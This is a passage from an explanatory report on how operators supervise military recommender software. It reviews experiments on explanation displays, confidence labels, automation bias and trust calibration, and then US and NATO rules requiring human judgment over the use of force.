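| Time for a correct choice | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 2.6 |
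| Joint accuracy | 83% | 87% |

The full display improved every measure in the table except correct rejection, which did not change significantly. An effect size, *d*, is a difference divided by the spread of the results. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The effect was medium to large for correct acceptance (0.57 to 0.70), smaller for sensitivity (0.32 to 0.39) and small for workload (0.16 to 0.20).

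The gain in joint accuracy is about four more correct choices per 100 missions. The full display also lets people improve on more reliable recommenders. With the sparse display, the formula puts the break-even reliability at about 84 per cent. With the full display it is about 89 per cent, provided that people would check a more reliable recommender just as carefully.

The results look less favourable when compared with the students' practice. Before the experiment, they completed 20 missions without a recommendation, choosing correctly about 83 per cent of the time and taking around 14 seconds. With the sparse display, they were faster but no more accurate. Everyone did the practice missions first, while still learning, so these were not a proper control, and the recommendation may have helped even less than this comparison implies. In the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, which had a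 proper control, recommendations gave a four-point benefit.

It is surprising that correct rejection did not improve at all, because the full display contained evidence of every mistake. If the software had overlooked rain on a vehicle's path, the rain symbol was missing from the graph. If it had miscalculated the effect, the graph showed the wrong number. A student could find the mistake by comparing the graph with the map.

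One possible reason is that the graph showed adjusted scores that students would otherwise have had to calculate. These scores were correct when the software was right, which helped students accept good advice quickly. When the software was wrong, the graph contained the same wrong scores, so it supported the bad recommendation and would help only students who checked its inputs. Even an error on the graph did not prove that the recommendation was wrong, because the experimenters put harmless errors into a tenth of the missions with good advice.

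Correct rejection improved in the IMPACT experiments but not in the Australian task, possibly because the IMPACT participants received a message that conflicted with the plan, and the reasons could help them see that the software had not used the message. Nothing in the Australian task drew attention to a missing symbol.

### Showing how confident the software is

About half of the 131 students also saw a label on each recommendation, either "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". They learned in training that these meant 90 and 60 per cent confidence, and the labels were accurate. Tatasciore and colleagues expected the lower label to prompt students to study the explanation more closely when the recommendation was more likely to be wrong.

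Overall, students who saw the labels did not differ significantly from the others in correct acceptance, correct rejection, sensitivity, decision time, workload, trust or usability. The labels also did not reliably increase the benefit of the full display. The only sign of an interaction was a borderline result for correct acceptance, where the full display helped slightly less when students had labels.

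Students did use the labels, though. The next table covers only the students who saw labels and averages their results over both displays. Joint accuracy is again calculated from the published rates.

| | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that were right | 60% | 90% |
| Correct acceptance | 87% | 91% |
| Correct rejection | 74% | 64% |
| Time for a correct choice | 12.0 s | 10.3 s |
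| Joint accuracy | 82% | 88% |

The higher label made students agree with the software more, so they accepted more good advice but also missed more mistakes. Their ability to tell good advice from bad (sensitivity) did not change significantly. Because each label appeared in half the missions, the two shifts roughly cancelled out.

When the software was somewhat confident, the students' decisions were 22 points more accurate than its recommendations, but when it was highly confident, they were about two points less accurate than if the students had accepted every recommendation. With the full display, the students did about as well in the highly confident missions as they would have by accepting everything. Accepting all the highly confident recommendations would have raised their overall accuracy by only about one point, but it would have halved the number they had to check.

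That policy would be dangerous if the labels were wrong. For example, software that has no record of a new minefield cannot lower its confidence because of it. Tatasciore and colleagues similarly warn that confidence information causes problems when the software has missed or cannot access relevant information.

They also describe experiments with better results. In a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter, pilots who saw the system's changing confidence were less likely to follow bad advice about ice on their aircraft. But the low-confidence advice was right only 25 per cent of the time, so pilots could do well by always rejecting it. The Australian students could not do well this way, because they would have rejected good advice in 60 per cent of the cases.

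Graded alarms have also helped people while they did another task. A confidence label may therefore be more useful to a busy operator who cannot check every recommendation. The 131 students had only one task, so their results do not show whether this is true.

### Letting people choose how much to see

If people ignore details that are always on the screen, they might read them more carefully when they have to ask for them. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, which reports two experiments with a recommender that was right 80 per cent of the time. Each student completed 50 missions with the sparse display, 50 with the full one and 50 in which they could choose between the two.

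The 73 students in the experiment had six seconds to look at each mission before rating its difficulty. When they could choose, they asked for the full display in 39 per cent of missions. They rated these missions 5.5 out of 10 for difficulty on average, compared with 3.9 for the others. The stakes made no significant difference to how often they asked for it, even though they knew that a mistake in a high-risk mission would cost them more of their bonus.

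Letting students choose the display did not improve their decisions. Correct acceptance was 88 per cent with the sparse display, 92 per cent with the full display and 91 per cent when students could choose. The last two rates did not differ significantly, nor did correct rejection, sensitivity or decision time differ significantly. Students also rated their workload higher in missions where they had to choose.

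Even the full display did not improve sensitivity this time. The researchers suspected that the early look at the mission had weakened the full display's benefit, or that switching randomly between displays had stopped students from developing a way to use it. So they ran a second experiment with 88 new students, removing the early look and putting each display in its own block.

These students asked for the full display in 43 per cent of missions, though 21 never asked for it and 12 always did. Correct acceptance was higher with the full display (*d* = 0.46) and when students could choose (*d* = 0.25) than with the sparse display. Again, neither arrangement significantly improved correct rejection or overall sensitivity. Students made correct choices slightly faster with the full display (*d* = 0.27), and workload did not differ significantly.

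Students trusted the recommender more when they could choose than when they had only the sparse display (*d* = 0.24), but they were not significantly better at judging its advice. A designer could easily mistake the higher trust for success.

Students who used a display in their first block had similar sensitivity with the full and sparse versions, but those who used it in their last block had higher sensitivity with the full version (*d* = 0.60). New operators may therefore need a good deal of experience before an explanation helps them, so a short trial could underestimate its value.

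The null result for letting students choose whether to see details is fairly informative. Tatasciore and colleagues set a minimum of 73 participants to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one the full display had produced in earlier work, though they could have missed a smaller one. Students may also have asked for details too rarely. In an earlier experiment they describe, people who could request more information did so in 68 per cent of missions. These people decided faster and trusted the system more than those who had to step through all the information in order, but were about equally accurate.

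### Time pressure and competing tasks

Operators are most likely to rely on a recommender when they are busy, so explanations would be especially valuable if they protected operators' judgement then. Two further experiments from the same university tested this, one by limiting the time for each choice and the other by adding a separate task without automated help. Tatasciore and colleagues report that fuller information improved sensitivity in both experiments without significantly increasing workload. Decision times did not differ significantly in the experiment with the separate task.

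But in the later paper by Tatasciore and colleagues, the fuller display did not offset the harm done by time pressure or the competing task. It improved people's choices both with and without those pressures. The improvement again came more from accepting good advice than from rejecting bad advice, and the fuller display made people more inclined to agree with the advice.

In at least one experiment on managing several uncrewed vehicles, more transparency made operators' judgments worse. Tatasciore and colleagues describe this 2021 study, led by Bhaskara, in which participants given more transparency correctly rejected fewer bad recommendations, were less able to tell good ones from bad (lower sensitivity), and were more likely to follow the software. Designers therefore can't assume that extra information will at worst be ignored.

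### What the reviews found

Bhaskara's 2017 review of the field found five studies that compared different amounts of information. Giving reasons for a recommendation generally improved performance, but giving more information than that had mixed effects. In one study, software recommended a new route for a convoy because of dense fog. Adding the reason improved people's choices only marginally, and adding the age of the fog report did not improve them. The experimenters thought the age had created ambiguity, perhaps because people did not know how to interpret it.

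Only one of the five studies measured situation awareness, which improved when people saw reasons and predictions but not when the display also showed uncertainty. Results for trust and usability varied across the studies, which is not surprising given how much their tasks and displays differed. In one experiment the software advised on convoy routes, while in another people only watched a robotic squad member.

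Later reviews and meta-analyses, published up to 2023, are more favourable. Tatasciore and colleagues summarise them as showing that more transparency can make people's use of automation more accurate without slowing decisions or adding workload. This result is averaged across fields as different as air traffic control and search and rescue, so a designer cannot use it to decide what information to show on a particular screen.

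A more closely matched comparison comes from the 2025 paper by Tatasciore and colleagues, who combined the results of six of their own group's experiments on choosing an uncrewed vehicle. They included the two disappointing ones described above. Across the six, the full display had these effects:

| Improved | No reliable change | Potential cost |
|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance, sensitivity, decision time, workload, trust and usability | Correct rejection | Stronger tendency to agree with the software |

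This analysis is more trustworthy because it includes null results, which researchers tend to publish less readily than positive findings. But all six experiments used the same or a very similar task, so a peculiarity of its display could affect them all. An experiment by an independent group using a different task would be a stronger test than a seventh experiment of the same kind.

The combined result suggests that explanations can help an organisation whose operators reject too much sound advice, but are much less useful for protecting people from the software's mistakes.

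### Explanation or extra information?

In most of these experiments, the fuller display gave people more facts as well as the software's reasons. Telling an operator that one aircraft is the fastest and another can detect pedestrians explains a recommendation, but the same facts would help her choose without one. Any improvement may therefore have come from the extra vehicle data rather than from the software's reasons.

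The Australian graph mixes the two in another way: it explains by showing the software's working, and it also does a calculation that people would otherwise have to do themselves. The experiment by Gegoff and colleagues showed graphs with and without a recommendation, but it did not clearly separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the calculation.

A further experiment could separate them more cleanly by giving everyone the same recommendations and dividing people into three groups:

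| Group | What people see besides the recommendation | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | Basic map and vehicle data | The starting point |
| Independent information | Correctly adjusted scores for both vehicles, from a separate calculation | The value of more task information |
| Explanation | The software's own scores, including any mistakes | The value of seeing how it reached its recommendation |

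Independent information should make mistakes easy to catch, because it would give the better vehicle better scores. If this information helped operators as much as the explanation did when recommendations were good, and more when they were bad, the designer should spend money on a second source. If the explanation helped more, seeing the software's reasoning would be valuable in itself.

On a real mission, operators usually can't check a recommendation against a fully independent and correct calculation, since anyone who had one would use it to make the recommendation. But they can realistically make partial checks with new information, such as a fresh weather report or a camera view of the fence. These can contradict the recommendation, whereas a graph of the recommender's own scores will usually support it.

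### From two options to a control station

Most participants in these experiments were students with an hour or two of practice. Tatasciore and colleagues note that studies with experts in more realistic settings, such as ship navigation and nuclear plants, have generally found better performance with more transparency. Skraaning and Jamieson, in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019), used a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant, where operators supervise many linked systems. Adding transparency across a whole workplace can also change people's roles and how they divide the work, and an experiment on a single recommendation cannot reveal those effects.

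Correct rejection is much easier in the experiments than at a control station because participants have only two options. When A is wrong, B is always right, so a participant who only senses a problem with A can still choose correctly. An operator with twelve vehicles may realise that the proposed aircraft is unsuitable and then pick another that is just as bad. For her, *b* should include only the cases in which she rejects a bad proposal and finds a good alternative, so it will probably be lower.

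The task also gave participants the weights for speed, fuel and concealment, so they knew exactly how to score a plan. In the Australian experiments, they also received feedback after every mission on whether they had applied the rules correctly. Operators on a real mission seldom get such feedback, so they have less chance to learn which signs of a mistake are reliable. Two competent officers might also disagree about which plan was best, and researchers would then have no agreed answer for calculating *a* or *b*.

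Finally, nobody in these tasks was trying to deceive the recommender. The Australian experimenters spread its mistakes across missions balanced for difficulty, but an opponent would try to cause a mistake when it would do the most harm. Suppose smugglers light a smoky fire so that the software predicts an aircraft's camera will be useless over the harbour. If the software then recommended a slower boat, the display could accurately give poor visibility as the reason, and every number in the explanation could match the planner's records. The operator would need a reason to suspect the smoke before rejecting the recommendation.

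## When do operators rely on a recommender too much or too little?

An operator relies on a recommender too much when she accepts its bad proposals, and too little when she rejects its good ones. Her trust is *calibrated* if it matches how likely the recommender is to be right in the current situation, not just on average.

Suppose a recommender responds to 100 alarms, 80 in clear weather and 20 in fog. It is right in 76 of the clear cases and 8 of the foggy ones, or 84 per cent overall. An operator who expects 84 per cent accuracy in all weather trusts it too little in clear weather, where it is right 95 per cent of the time, and far too much in fog, where it is right 40 per cent of the time. If each alarm offers only two options, she makes 84 correct decisions by accepting every recommendation, and 88 by accepting in clear weather and taking the other option in fog.

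A higher trust rating is therefore an improvement only if the operator used to trust the software less than it deserved. A single rating for a whole session also can't show whether her trust rose in clear weather or in fog.

Distrust would have been justified in the US Air Force's 2025 trials, where the software proposed a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. In a US Army experiment with a route-planning agent, eight of the 60 participants showed unjustified trust by accepting all six of the agent's bad suggestions, although they knew it was not completely reliable.

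Distrust can be unjustified too. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on software too much. It can lead an operator to accept a bad proposal, or to do nothing about a problem because the software gave no alert. *Complacency*, a related term, means checking the software less than the situation requires. Most experiments count only accepted bad proposals, so they would not count an operator's failure to act on a drifting boat because the recommender proposed nothing.

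### Changing reliability and explanation together

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a fuller explanation could prevent both over-reliance and under-reliance. Each of the 193 participants completed 120 missions of the vehicle-choice task described earlier.

About half the participants used a recommender that was 65 per cent reliable, and the rest used one that was 90 per cent reliable. Gegoff and colleagues counted a mission as reliable only if the software's information and choice were both correct. The software sometimes chose the right vehicle despite an error in its information, so its choices were right more often than these percentages suggest. Participants did not know the percentages, but were told in training that the software was either "only reasonably reliable" or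 "highly reliable" though imperfect. After each mission, they also learned whether the software's choice and information had been correct.

Within each half, some participants saw a graph of the software's final scores, and the others saw a version that also showed the adjustments behind each score. Participants had to choose a vehicle and say whether the software's information was accurate. In the first row of the table, a good recommendation counts as handled correctly only if the participant got both answers right.

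| Measure | 65% reliable | 90% reliable | Scores only | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good recommendations handled correctly | 88% | 93% | 88% | 94% |
| Time for a correct choice | 17.2 s | 14.3 s | 18.0 s | 13.5 s |
| Workload (out of 100) | No significant difference | No significant difference | 57.6 | 53.0 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.30 | 3.14 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

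The fuller display offset poor reliability when the recommendations were good. Among people who saw only the scores, those with the less reliable software handled good recommendations much worse (*d* = 1.06). Among people with the fuller display, reliability made no significant difference. They could apparently judge each recommendation on its merits instead of rejecting it because of the software's earlier mistakes. Two earlier experiments that Gegoff and colleagues describe also varied both reliability and transparency, but neither found that one changed the effect of the other.

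The fuller display did not help people catch bad recommendations from the more reliable software. People who had it rejected 65 per cent of them, compared with 67 per cent for people who saw only the scores. With the less reliable software, people who had the fuller display rejected 76 per cent of the bad recommendations. This suggests that they checked less when they expected the software to be right.

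The evidence for that drop from 76 to 65 per cent is fairly weak. It comes from a planned comparison with a p-value of 0.02, which appears to be one-sided and would be about 0.04 on a two-sided test. In the overall analysis, neither reliability, the display nor their combination had a significant effect on correct rejection. Each person with the more reliable software saw at most 12 bad recommendations. Gegoff and colleagues did not track eye movements, so they could not tell whether people had skipped the extra details or looked at them without understanding them.

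People in this experiment trusted the software more when it was more reliable on average, as they should. But those who trusted it more were no better at noticing when it was wrong.

### RoboLeader and the effect of more reasons

Everyone in that experiment saw at least some of the software's working, but Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) included people who saw none. Their experiments, reported in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, used RoboLeader, a software agent that manages several robots for one person.

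Participants supervised a simulated convoy of their own crewed vehicle, an uncrewed aircraft and an uncrewed ground vehicle. Over three half-hour missions, RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes, six of which were wrong. Messages from a commander contained the information participants needed to spot the wrong ones. Participants also had to look for threats on camera feeds and answer the commander's questions.

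Sixty people took part in the first experiment, 20 in each of three groups. One group saw only RoboLeader's suggestion. Another also saw the reason for it, and the third saw the reason and the age, in hours, of the information behind it. The second experiment divided 60 new people in the same way, but the map now showed hazards on the suggested route as well as the current one. The reasons now included how much weight RoboLeader gave each hazard.

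| What RoboLeader showed | Bad suggestions accepted, out of 6 (first experiment) | Correct decisions, out of 18 (first) | Trust, 12 to 84 (first) | Bad suggestions accepted, out of 6 (second) | Correct decisions, out of 18 (second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 3.25 | 14.1 | 58.6 | 1.00 | 13.2 |
| Suggestion and reason | 1.14 | 15.7 | 54.4 | 0.90 | 13.3 |
| Suggestion, reason and age of information | 2.65 | 14.7 | 61.6 | 1.50 | 13.4 |

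In the first experiment, showing operators the reason for the agent's suggestions cut their acceptance of bad ones from 54 to 19 per cent. Also showing the age of the information raised acceptance to 44 per cent. Both changes were statistically significant.

Wright and colleagues attribute the reversal to the ambiguous meaning of a report's age. A four-hour-old hazard report could be a reason either to stay on the current road or to ignore the report. The reversal is therefore better evidence that unclear information causes problems than that too much information does.

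The group that accepted the fewest bad suggestions had the lowest trust. The group that also saw the age of the information had significantly higher trust, but accepted more than twice as many bad suggestions.

In the second experiment, the three groups did not differ significantly in how many bad suggestions they accepted. The clearest change from the first experiment was among people who saw only the suggestion. With hazards marked on both routes, they accepted an average of 1.00 bad suggestion instead of 3.25.

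However, their total score did not improve. It implies 4.8 mistakes per person, and only one of these was accepting a bad suggestion, so the rest, almost four, must have been rejections of good suggestions. In the first experiment, the equivalent group rejected fewer than one good suggestion per person. A rough calculation from these averages gives a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 1.4 in both experiments. The extra map information seems to have made people more suspicious of RoboLeader without making them better at telling when it was wrong. The experiments were separate, though, so differences between the participants could also have contributed.

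People can accept a bad suggestion even after thinking hard about it, although Wright and colleagues counted every such acceptance as a sign of complacency. In the second experiment, people who saw reasons without the age of the information spent about 14 seconds on the bad suggestions they accepted and 11 on those they rejected. The difference was not significant, but the times don't suggest that they approved suggestions without reading them.

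### Showing the situation instead of the reasoning

Srivastava and Feigh (2024), in *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance*, compared explanations with another way of helping people judge advice. They analysed data from 180 people, who each decided ten times whether to land a simulated probe on Mars. The software that advised them to land or abort was right 60 per cent of the time and failed in particular weather conditions.

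One group of participants received *task context*, three screens showing position data, the weather and the probe's expected angle of entry. A second group received an explanation, a single sentence naming the two or three flight measurements behind the software's advice. A third group received both, and a fourth received neither. The software already used the information in the task context, but seeing it let people form their own view of the situation and notice when the advice didn't fit.

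| | Task context | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions (about 70% with neither) | About 80% | About 80% |
| Over-reliance | Fewer changes of mind to match the software | Slightly more changes of mind to match it |
| Error detection | Better at identifying the conditions in which the software failed | Worse at identifying them |
| Mental demand | Higher than with neither, and slightly higher than with an explanation | Higher than with neither |

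The case for context over explanations depends on the second and third rows, and the evidence for the second is limited. Srivastava and Feigh report that the four groups differed in how often people changed their minds to match the software (p < 0.0001), but their published test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02. The test also covers all four groups together, so it does not show that the context and explanation groups differed from each other.

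The context groups also had the extra task of saying whether conditions were safe enough for a landing before they saw the proposed flight path. Answering that question may have helped them as much as the information did. The data for the groups with context alone and with neither also came from earlier experiments.

*Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness*, an earlier study of the same technique, also found that context reduced over-reliance and helped people work out when to trust the software. Neither study tested information that the software lacked. An operator who knows that a bridge has collapsed can reject a route across it even if the software's data and reasoning look perfect, but she could not learn of the collapse from context taken from that data.

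### Why operators stop checking

A long run of good advice makes checking seem like wasted effort. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Gegoff and colleagues note that some theorists think it sensible to check reliable software less, because checking takes time and rarely finds errors.

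Operators can easily infer too much from a run of correct proposals. A recommender that is wrong one time in 20 has a 36 per cent chance of getting 20 proposals in a row right. A run of successes in clear weather is also very weak evidence of how the software will perform in fog.

Time pressure encourages acceptance because approving a proposal is usually quicker than checking it. Suppose six proposals arrive in a minute, and the operator needs 20 seconds to check one or three seconds to approve it unread. She can check at most two and has to approve the other four unread, even if she distrusts the software. Rejecting a proposal takes longer still if she has to find an alternative. But people also over-relied on suggestions in the RoboLeader experiments, where the simulation paused once they had acknowledged a suggestion and they could take as long as they liked to decide.

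The operator and the software may also make the same mistake, for example because they use the same outdated map. Their agreement then looks like confirmation even though both are wrong. Suppose each of 100 missions has two options. The software picks the right one in 90 missions, and an operator judging for herself picks it in 80. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on the right option in 72 missions and on the wrong one in 2, so they are right 97 per cent of the time when they agree.

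Now suppose that five of the software's ten mistakes come from a map that also misleads the operator. The operator and the software will agree on the wrong option in those five missions and, on average, in one of the other five. When they agree, they are right only 92 per cent of the time, and an agreed decision is almost three times as likely to be wrong as before. Giving the operator the software's own data as context could cause this problem if the data are wrong.

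### Evidence from cadets and pilots

Kahn and colleagues tested whether future army officers are more prone to automation bias than civilians. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, identified aircraft in pictures as friendly or hostile. They had seven or ten seconds for each picture, and part of the aircraft was often hidden. After most answers they received advice, supposedly from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. They were compared with 702 civilians from nine countries, all 25 or younger and with some university education, who had done the same test in 2022.

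Cadets changed their answers 6.5 per cent of the time and civilians 11.6 per cent. The paper's summary tables give higher rates, 14 and 23 per cent, but a similar ratio. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias and have better calibrated trust. They suggest military education may be the reason but say they cannot prove it.

Another explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. In practice rounds without advice, they were right 77 per cent of the time and civilians 52 per cent, which is close to guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The overall rate of changed answers also includes both people who followed bad advice and people who let good advice correct a mistake.

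Cadets followed advice much less often than civilians, although the two groups gave almost the same trust ratings (0.61 out of 1 for cadets and 0.59 for civilians).

Evidence from experienced personnel is scarcer. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes a simulation in which pilots watched four Collaborative Combat Aircraft for errors and chose one to strike a target. Including an unreliable aircraft did not significantly reduce experienced pilots' trust. This is a good result if they kept trusting the aircraft that worked properly, but a worrying one if they kept trusting the faulty aircraft.

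### Remedies for misplaced reliance

Adding explanations often fails to reduce over-reliance. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots that reviews earlier research, cites five studies with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the advice took less effort than doing the task unaided. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) similarly concludes that an explanation has to make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it.

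The remedy for over-reliance with the best direct evidence is to make people commit to their own judgement before they see the recommendation, or to withhold information from them at first. *AI Watchdog* calls these methods *cognitive forcing* and reports that they reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do in one-off decisions. But three such methods failed in an experiment where 373 people assessed the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, particularly among participants who were less inclined to think hard about problems.

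Everyone in Srivastava and Feigh's experiment made a decision before seeing the advice. Even when given context or an explanation, they ended up agreeing with about 40 per cent of the wrong advice. Some had probably made the same mistake on their own, so not all of that agreement was deference to the software.

An independent judgement also takes time that the recommender was meant to save. In the simulated Allied IMPACT trials, operators had 35 tasks in an hour. If each independent judgement took 15 seconds, all 35 would take almost nine minutes. A control station could require operators to judge first only when a mistake would be serious, such as before sending the last available aircraft away from the harbour.

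A system could restrict when advice appears by delaying it until the operator has looked at the map, or by showing it less often. Cummings and colleagues found better search results with less frequent prompts, which supports interrupting operators less but does not show that they were better at judging each proposal. It is also unclear whether withholding part of the answer helps. *AI Watchdog* reports that partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions reduced it more.

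Some evidence suggests that people respond to a track record. Kahn and colleagues told participants either that the source of the advice had undergone extensive testing or that testing was still under way. Cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when told the source was well tested and 4.6 per cent when told testing was under way, while civilians barely responded. But the experimenters had chosen at random whether the advice was right, so the supposedly well-tested source was no more accurate than the other, and the cadets' response, though reasonable, could not have improved their decisions.

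A real track record would be more useful if it gave separate figures for different conditions. In the earlier example, an operator who knew that the recommender was right in only 8 of 20 foggy cases could learn to overrule it in fog. But with so few cases, its true success rate in fog could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 60 per cent. Records are least precise for rare situations, where operators often need them most.

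In training with failures, operators practise with a recommender that makes mistakes so that they learn to recognise them. The evidence that this helps is indirect. Lyell and Coiera's finding suggests that occasional failures keep people alert, and in Gegoff and colleagues' experiment, people who had the fuller display caught more mistakes when the software made more of them. But those who saw only the scores became worse at using good advice when the software was unreliable, and they did not catch significantly more of the bad advice. Badly designed training could have the same effect.

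A direct test would give two groups of operators the same number of practice missions, with the recommender making realistic mistakes in only one group's missions. Both groups would then use the same highly reliable recommender until they were used to it. The training would have worked if the group that practised with mistakes rejected more bad proposals than the other group and still accepted as many good ones.

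## What does supervising a recommender require in military command?

An operator in a command post has to tell good proposals from bad ones while working under a commander's orders. She may also have to stop a task she approved earlier, and she has to answer for the result. An explanation of the recommendation gives her only part of what she needs to do all this.

| Duty | Information the operator needs | What an explanation cannot supply |
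|---|---|---|
| Compare the proposal with the commander's intent | Current orders and the purpose behind them | Orders that nobody has entered into the software |
| Notice missing information | The age and source of the data, and reports from elsewhere | Facts and criteria that the software lacks |
| Change or stop the task | Other available vehicles, and how long a recall will still work | The time, authority and radio link to act |
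| Account for the decision | A record of what she saw and knew | Her own reasons |

Suppose the commander wants the harbour watched because a supply ship is due, but has told only the operator. The planner proposes moving the harbour aircraft to the north fence because it is the fastest aircraft and has enough fuel. This explanation is accurate, but the operator should still reject the proposal because the aircraft is needed at the harbour.

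An operator who approves a recommendation to send an aircraft needs to know how long she can change her mind. Suppose the aircraft is leaving a harbour for a fence eight minutes away, and the harbour must have cover within five minutes of an alarm. Once the aircraft has flown for more than five minutes, it can't return in time. The display should show that deadline, because an explanation of why the planner chose the aircraft wouldn't include it.

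An approval can also go out of date. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a drone swarm sent to attack a tank formation that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks scatter before the drones arrive, it is unclear whether the approval covers hunting them one by one, or whether the commander who gave it would be responsible if the drones then broke the law of war.

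A human commander must still account for a decision even when every source supported it. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to an approaching enemy. He authorised his men to fire, but they engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

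### Binding rules on human judgment

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which binds the whole department. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Trained operators must be able to readily understand the interface, see the system's status, and turn its functions on and off by clear procedures.

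The directive also applies the department's 2020 ethical principles to AI in these weapons. Under these principles, people remain responsible for developing, deploying and using the AI. The "traceable" principle requires "relevant personnel" to have an appropriate understanding of the technology and to be able to audit its methods and data sources. Those personnel could be test engineers, so the principle does not guarantee that an operator will see the reasons for each recommendation.

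The directive also does not require a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed this out about the previous version, and the 2023 version still permits autonomous weapons if they pass the required reviews. "Appropriate levels" has no agreed definition. According to Just Security, the United States told the UN in 2016 that the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates. That flexibility lets one rule cover many weapons, but an operator cannot use it to work out how many seconds she should have to judge a proposal.

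The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary with concerns about a rapid update, including that it could curtail operators' judgment over the use of force. The 90 days ended on 3 September without a reliable public report of a new text.

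The memorandum is an order to government agencies, and it covers more than weapons. All AI that national security agencies adopt, including recommenders, must be "controllable", meaning that someone can monitor its operation and outcomes and take corrective action. The memorandum's accountability clause is narrower than its title suggests, because it holds commanders responsible for protecting civil liberties but does not discuss responsibility for a mistaken strike.

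### Guidance and proposals

The Pentagon also has six "responsible AI" tenets, set out in a 2021 memo, which emphasize oversight, verification and monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog. The reviewers surveyed officials from ten AI projects, some meant to improve tactical decisions. Four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment. Some projects were still at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, stressed that the tenets are in a memo, "not a department instruction".

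NATO's principles are also commitments with no means of enforcement. In its 2021 AI strategy, the alliance called for appropriate judgment and care, clear human responsibility, and applications that people can understand and trace. Each country has to turn these principles into its own rules. The principles do not specify what an operator must know before approving a proposal.

American targeting doctrine may be moving towards less human control. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an unpublished revision of the doctrine from April 2026. The revision describes current practice as "human in the loop", where a person initiates actions, and describes future systems in which AI initiates them and people monitor. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. A recommender doesn't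 exactly fit either of the revision's categories, because software proposes the action and the operator starts it.

Congress has considered stricter rules. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that a Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence act would require that operators have ways to supervise these systems and intervene. Liang thought the draft's path through Congress was uncertain.

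### When the rules cover a system that only recommends

Directive 3000.09 excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems, so whether it applies to a recommender depends on what the software is connected to.

| What the software does | Does the directive apply? |
|---|---|
| Proposes sending an unarmed aircraft to inspect the fence | No |
| Points out possible targets within an armed system and leaves the selection to the operator | Yes, as part of a semi-autonomous weapon system |
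| Selects a target and fires unless the operator vetoes it | Yes, as part of an autonomous weapon system |
| Proposes courses of action from a separate command program | Unclear |

Just Security identifies the last case as a gap. The House draft of the 2027 act would address it by requiring the Pentagon to have guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions about force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. A person who orders an attack still has to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, whatever the software's category.

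The distinction between the second and third rows affects whether a weapon needs senior review. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, with exceptions such as some supervised defences against incoming attacks. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this review. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The Institute for Law & AI lists a waiver policy for autonomous weapons among the notable provisions of the 2026 defence act.

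A weapon can be exempt from senior review if an operator selects each target. The Department of Defense's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon requires the operator to retain control over that selection but sets no minimum time for making it. A weapon may therefore still formally count as semi-autonomous if its operator approves whatever the software highlights.

### Six thousand options in an hour

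In the Air Force's second 2025 sprint, one vendor's software could produce 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour. Ten seconds of review for each option would take:

6,000 × 10 seconds = 60,000 seconds, or 16 hours 40 minutes

One vendor's software produces roughly 300 options for each problem. An operator with an hour for 20 problems has three minutes for each, which is enough to look at 18 options. Looking at all of them in that hour would take about 17 people, so if she works alone, about 94 per cent of the options must be discarded before she starts.

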